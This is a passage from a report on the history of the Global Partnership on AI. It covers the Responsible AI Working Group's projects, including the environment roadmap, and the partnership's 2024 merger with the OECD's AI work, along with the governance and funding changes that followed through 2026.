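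The ministers responded in their Tokyo declaration (GPAI, 2022), where they welcomed the annual report and took note of the experts' recommendations "on ongoing AI trends and topics to be considered by GPAI". In diplomatic texts, to "take note" usually means to acknowledge something without accepting it. The wording is also odd because it refers to topics for GPAI, whereas the twelve recommendations asked governments to act. The ministers looked forward to the 2023 projects and encouraged members to work closely with the experts, but they did not take up the contests or the measurement tools.

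A year later, in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers applauded the experts' contributions to projects but did not mention the annual report, though they may have discussed it at the meeting in New Delhi. They went further on adoption than they had in Tokyo, committing to "undertaking the adoption of relevant projects" in line with each country's circumstances and priorities. This answered the experts' first recommendation of 2022, at least in principle, but the ministers named no project and promised no money. Adoption in this sense also included supporting a project, which a government could do without accepting its findings.

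In neither declaration did the ministers issue a recommendation based on a report by the working group.

### The environment project from idea to ministers

The environment project shows how the process worked, although most of its early stages came before the 2022 rules. It began as the committee on climate change that the group planned in November 2020. When the group had to choose among its ideas in 2021, climate was easy to justify because GPAI's members had already made commitments under the Paris Agreement. The group named the project the Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment (RAISE). Like the committee, it covered biodiversity as well as climate, though work on biodiversity began only in 2022.

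Raja Chatila led it with Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, who was then an observer in the group. Their committee had four other members, two observers and 20 invited specialists. Two of the specialists worked for the British government's Office for AI and one for the European Commission, so some governments had staff involved in the project long before a report reached ministers.

The committee produced its 2021 roadmap with two outside organisations, Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate. It advised governments on three matters:

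- how to support useful applications, such as forecasting solar power, with better data, research money and help with deployment;
- how to reduce the harm AI does to the climate, through its own energy use and through applications that raise emissions;
- how to build the skills and institutions needed for both.

Some of this advice came close to policy-making. For instance, the experts wanted governments to consider climate effects in AI regulation and public procurement. But GPAI's limits allowed the experts to advise each government on its own rules, and the disclaimer made clear that the advice was the experts' alone.

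The experts presented the roadmap at COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference, and at GPAI's Paris summit that November. The Steering Committee agreed to a second year. The plan for 2022 included a "Global Climate & AI Index" to compare progress against the roadmap, but the index does not appear among that year's results. The project instead produced a guide for electricity companies, a draft report on biodiversity and a joint report with the OECD on the environmental footprint of AI.

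The joint report separates direct effects from indirect ones. Direct effects, which are mostly harmful, come from making, transporting, running and disposing of the computing equipment. Indirect effects depend on what people use AI for. A smarter electricity grid may cut emissions, while an application that encourages people to consume more may raise them. The report also identifies five gaps in measurement, including the lack of common standards and the difficulty of separating AI from other computing.

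The work drew on experts from both GPAI and the OECD. The OECD's expert group on AI computing and climate advised on the text. Its listed participants included Jack Clark of the working group and two of the working group's OECD observers. GPAI's usual disclaimer, that its reports do not reflect the OECD's views, is hard to apply to a report that the OECD helped to write and was due to publish.

The experts included the project's results in their 2022 annual report, and the ministers in Tokyo expressed appreciation for GPAI's work on "data trusts, pandemic response and climate change". Their declaration contains nothing more specific about the project.

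The United Kingdom did considerably more. It provided funding that the experts called significant for a catalogue of data on reaching net-zero emissions, and its business and energy department worked with the Centre for AI and Climate on a shared data space for AI developers. These projects put the roadmap's first recommendation, on access to data, into practice without a decision by the Ministerial Council.

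## The merger with the OECD's AI work and what followed (2024 to 2026)

GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, partly because its members faced a deadline. The OECD hosted the Secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that expired in December 2023. Members spent 2023 negotiating a replacement but did not agree on one. They extended the old agreement to 30 June 2024, and 18 of them formed a group to work out what GPAI should become.

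In March 2024 the group presented two options, according to the concept note GPAI (2024) prepared for its ministers. GPAI could keep its structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its own name. The Executive Council chose the second on 7 March. Members then asked for clearer wording on the support centres, the budget and the equal status of countries outside the OECD. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as approval. The note gives no reason for the failure of the hosting talks.

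### The case against GPAI's design

In September 2024 Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the Brookings commentary on GPAI's history, argued that the partnership had struggled with its structure, budget and mission, and that the merger would fix all three. He was well placed to see GPAI's problems, but he was also recommending his former employer as the solution. He had directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation for more than a decade before retiring in July 2023, according to his OECD biography, *Andrew Wyckoff*. He also oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI, one of the bodies that GPAI joined, according to his Brookings biography, also titled *Andrew Wyckoff*.

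Wyckoff criticises the structure because "all the substantive work was overseen and organized by two countries", Canada and France, through their centres, so other members felt little ownership. The 2022 rules, however, gave the centres mainly a supporting role. The OECD also had a standing invitation to every working group, and its experts helped with the report on AI's environmental footprint, contrary to Wyckoff's claim that it had no clear channel for contributing.

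His argument is stronger if control means staff and money. Canada and France paid for the centres that served all four groups, provided the base funding for projects and chose the responsible AI group's first co-chairs. One of the five aims in CEIMIA's 2021 strategy was to showcase AI work from Quebec and the rest of Canada. In 2024–25, 86% of its projects had a Canadian partner, according to its *Rapport d'activités*, though this figure includes projects outside GPAI. A Canadian partner does not control a project, but an official from another member country could reasonably wonder whose programme it was.

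The members had started to loosen this arrangement before the merger. In December 2023 they appointed a third support centre, which Wyckoff does not mention, to work on generative AI at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo.

Wyckoff claims that governments find it "nearly impossible" to give money to another country's centre. This is too strong, since CEIMIA, a non-profit organisation, had secured C$5.4 million from the United Kingdom and C$1.5 million from Singapore by March 2024, according to its *Activity Report* for 2023–24. But that money came from only two governments and was tied to particular projects, mostly on data. Wyckoff's broader point, that GPAI lacked a stable budget, is better supported, because many projects in the 2024 plan had to wait for a government to "adopt" them. He estimates that a new international body needs at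 least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

The complaint about mission fits the record best. Wyckoff says that experts joined expecting to shape policy, while governments wanted practical tools and kept policy-making for themselves, as the founders had agreed in 2020. The working group did sometimes write as if it were advising a regulator. In July 2023 it published a report calling for detection mechanisms as a condition of releasing the most advanced AI models to the public. The OECD's archive page, *Working Group on Responsible AI*, credits the group's social media project with influencing the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The page gives no details.

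Wyckoff also says that the confusion led to "a dearth of useful outputs". CEIMIA gives a different account in its reports, though it did not write them as a reply. It counts 87 project outputs between 2021 and March 2025, and more than 60 organisations that tested or adopted them. These figures are CEIMIA's own and cover more than the responsible AI group. Weave, an open data platform that builds on the group's climate work, is a more concrete example of an idea from the group becoming a tool that people use. It has more than £1.2 million in British funding, and the British government paid for most of its development. The platform holds smart-meter data from over two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it.

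### The New Delhi agreement

Members announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, which India hosted as GPAI chair. The OECD (2024) put the membership at 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part.

All of them joined on an "equal footing", which the concept note defines as no distinction between members in any part of the partnership's operation. A country outside the OECD can chair meetings, block a decision and help set the budget. This equality is limited because the partnership works under OECD rules and its budget is part of the OECD's overall budget.

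The new structure has three governing bodies. The Plenary, where all members sit, meets at least twice a year and takes most of the decisions. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals for it between meetings. The Council brings ministers together, usually once a year, to give general direction and endorse results. For the experts, several things changed at once:

| Matter | GPAI under the 2022 rules | Integrated partnership |
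|---|---|---|
| Approving the year's work | Executive Council, by two-thirds majority if a member objected | Plenary, by consensus |
| Preparing the plan | Steering Committee, half governments and half experts | Steering Group of governments, stakeholders, centres and expert co-chairs, with no power to decide |
| Approving a report | The experts who led the project | Plenary |
| Experts' report to ministers | Annual report to the Ministerial Council | No equivalent in the concept note |
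| Payment for the Secretariat | €54,000 | €20,000 from members that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget |

The change in who approves reports matters most, because a single government can now hold up a report that would carry GPAI's name. But an approved report now has the members' support, and Wyckoff expects such work to contribute directly to the OECD's policy recommendations.

A single expert community, formed from GPAI's experts and the OECD's own network, sits below the governing bodies. GPAI had about 150 experts in March 2024, and the combined community has more than 500. Member governments nominate experts, and the OECD Secretariat can invite others to fill gaps. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members*, issued for its own network in July 2024, the Secretariat also nominates the co-chairs of expert groups in consultation with member countries, whereas GPAI's working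 groups had elected theirs. The guidelines describe the groups as advisory and give them no power to make official decisions.

### What became of the working group

GPAI does not seem to have formally closed the Responsible AI Working Group. The concept note listed it among ten groups that would enter the new community, four from GPAI and six from the OECD. The groups were to resume meeting in September 2024 while the Secretariat looked for gaps and duplication. The OECD's groups already covered AI risk and accountability, and computing and climate, so there was some duplication.

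The group's last reports date from November 2024, the best available date for the end of its work as a separate body. The new Plenary met in Paris that month. The archive page describes the group's final six projects as part of GPAI's "previous governance", but in the present tense, as if they were still under way. The site menu on the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a page from December 2026, still links to the group alongside the OECD's own subjects. CEIMIA describes its support for the group in the past tense.

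The members are harder to follow. GPAI planned to contact every expert about the new community, which sets no time limit on participation, so nobody had to leave. One founding member, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chaired a meeting of the OECD's AI Futures group in November 2024, according to an attendee's account (Emerj, *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, 2024). She may have held that role before the merger. If so, her role is an example of the existing overlap between the two networks.

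Most of the six projects finished with a set of reports. The project on gender equality and diversity, for example, consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries and produced 14 recommendations and a guide for governments. Another, shared with the data governance group, produced advice on making public-sector algorithms more transparent, with case studies from Chile, the EU and the United Kingdom.

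The project on scaling responsible AI solutions continued after the group ended. According to CEIMIA's *Scaling responsible artificial intelligence solutions*, Rossi led it with a co-founder of the non-profit AI Commons. Development teams apply through a public call. Experts then assess how responsible each team's system is and what stops it from growing, and mentor the team on both. The lessons go into a report for governments and other developers.

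In 2024 the project expanded in West Africa with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre. CEIMIA and its partners trained 40 African mentors, about 20 of whom now lead the work there. A call for a third international group of teams followed in 2025, and the project continued in 2026. It probably survived because it suited the centres well. It needs mentors and a modest budget, but it does not need governments to agree on any conclusions.

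### How projects and reports move now

Since the merger, a project can take one of two routes. The first is for work in the partnership's official programme, which the Plenary approves. Members of the Steering Group, including the centres and the expert groups' co-chairs, can propose projects for it. A report then goes through four steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
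2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, followed by the Plenary.
3. The Secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary approves the report and clears it for publication with the GPAI and OECD logos.

On this route the Secretariat does the writing and the experts advise.

The second route is for "GPAI Associated Projects", which experts and centres run outside the official programme. Those proposing a project notify members through the Secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and its use of the associated brand. The concept note does not explain what happens if a government objects. These projects get no money from the partnership's budget, and they use a separate visual identity to distinguish them from approved work.

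The second route is much closer to how the working group operated. It leaves experts more freedom, but an associated report has no guaranteed place on the ministers' agenda. Experts reach ministers mainly through the Plenary, where the co-chairs of their groups can speak as observers but do not take part in decisions. The centres and other stakeholders also attend the Council.

### The three centres

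The Montreal, Paris and Tokyo centres mostly run associated projects. Their work has four parts, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*: a yearly innovation workshop to find ideas, a "lab" for experiments, an "incubator" to develop promising projects with governments, and an "academy" for training. CEIMIA, Inria and NICT signed a cooperation agreement after the 2024 workshop in Paris. Montreal and Paris used to divide the work strictly by working group, but the centres no longer do.

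The centres' plan for 2026 included nine associated projects. Besides the scaling project, they include a guide to help governments share data for AI, a network of laboratories studying AI at work, and an exchange between students on three continents. Two new projects came out of the May 2025 workshop in Tokyo, which drew 140 people from 36 countries. One aims to build datasets and models for languages and cultures that AI serves poorly, and the other will collect examples of good practice on an open platform.

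The fourth workshop took place in Brazil on 19 and 20 May 2026, at the invitation of the country's science ministry, with CEIMIA as lead organiser. It had 75 participants from more than fifteen countries, fewer than the one in Tokyo, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). They discussed AI literacy, international cooperation, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity. CEIMIA pointed out that these subjects reflected Canadian priorities, and its executive director, Sophie Fallaha, said the centre intended to align its future work with Canada's coming AI strategy. That is understandable, since the centre depends on Canadian support, but it is also the kind of national influence that Wyckoff had criticised.

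### The Council of February 2026 and CEIMIA's finances

Ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. The meeting was co-chaired by South Korea and Singapore, which is not an OECD member. The Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the European Union. New members need the consent of all existing ones. They must also adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show an active role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

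The ministers called the merger a success in the summary that GPAI (2026) published, but this is weak evidence that it worked because they were judging their own decision. Most of their priorities build on the OECD's existing databases and analysis. They wanted better data on national policies, computing capacity and investment; wider use of the Hiroshima code's reporting system; and more analysis of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They also backed a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, a policy toolkit and work on agriculture. They welcomed an update from the three centres but did not name any of the associated projects among their priorities.

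CEIMIA therefore has to find much of its project money elsewhere. By March 2025 it had taken part in projects worth C$12.1 million since it began. About C$4 million of this was start-up funding, and C$8.1 million was for expanding projects. The amount for expanding projects had been just over C$7.7 million a year earlier, and CEIMIA had added no new names to its list of main funders since then.

Canada's federal government originally committed to fund the centre for five years from its opening in June 2020, so the funding would have run out in 2025 without a renewal. In 2026 the OECD still describes all three centres as nationally funded, but gives no amounts. For 2025–26, CEIMIA planned to diversify its income and strengthen the network with Paris and Tokyo.
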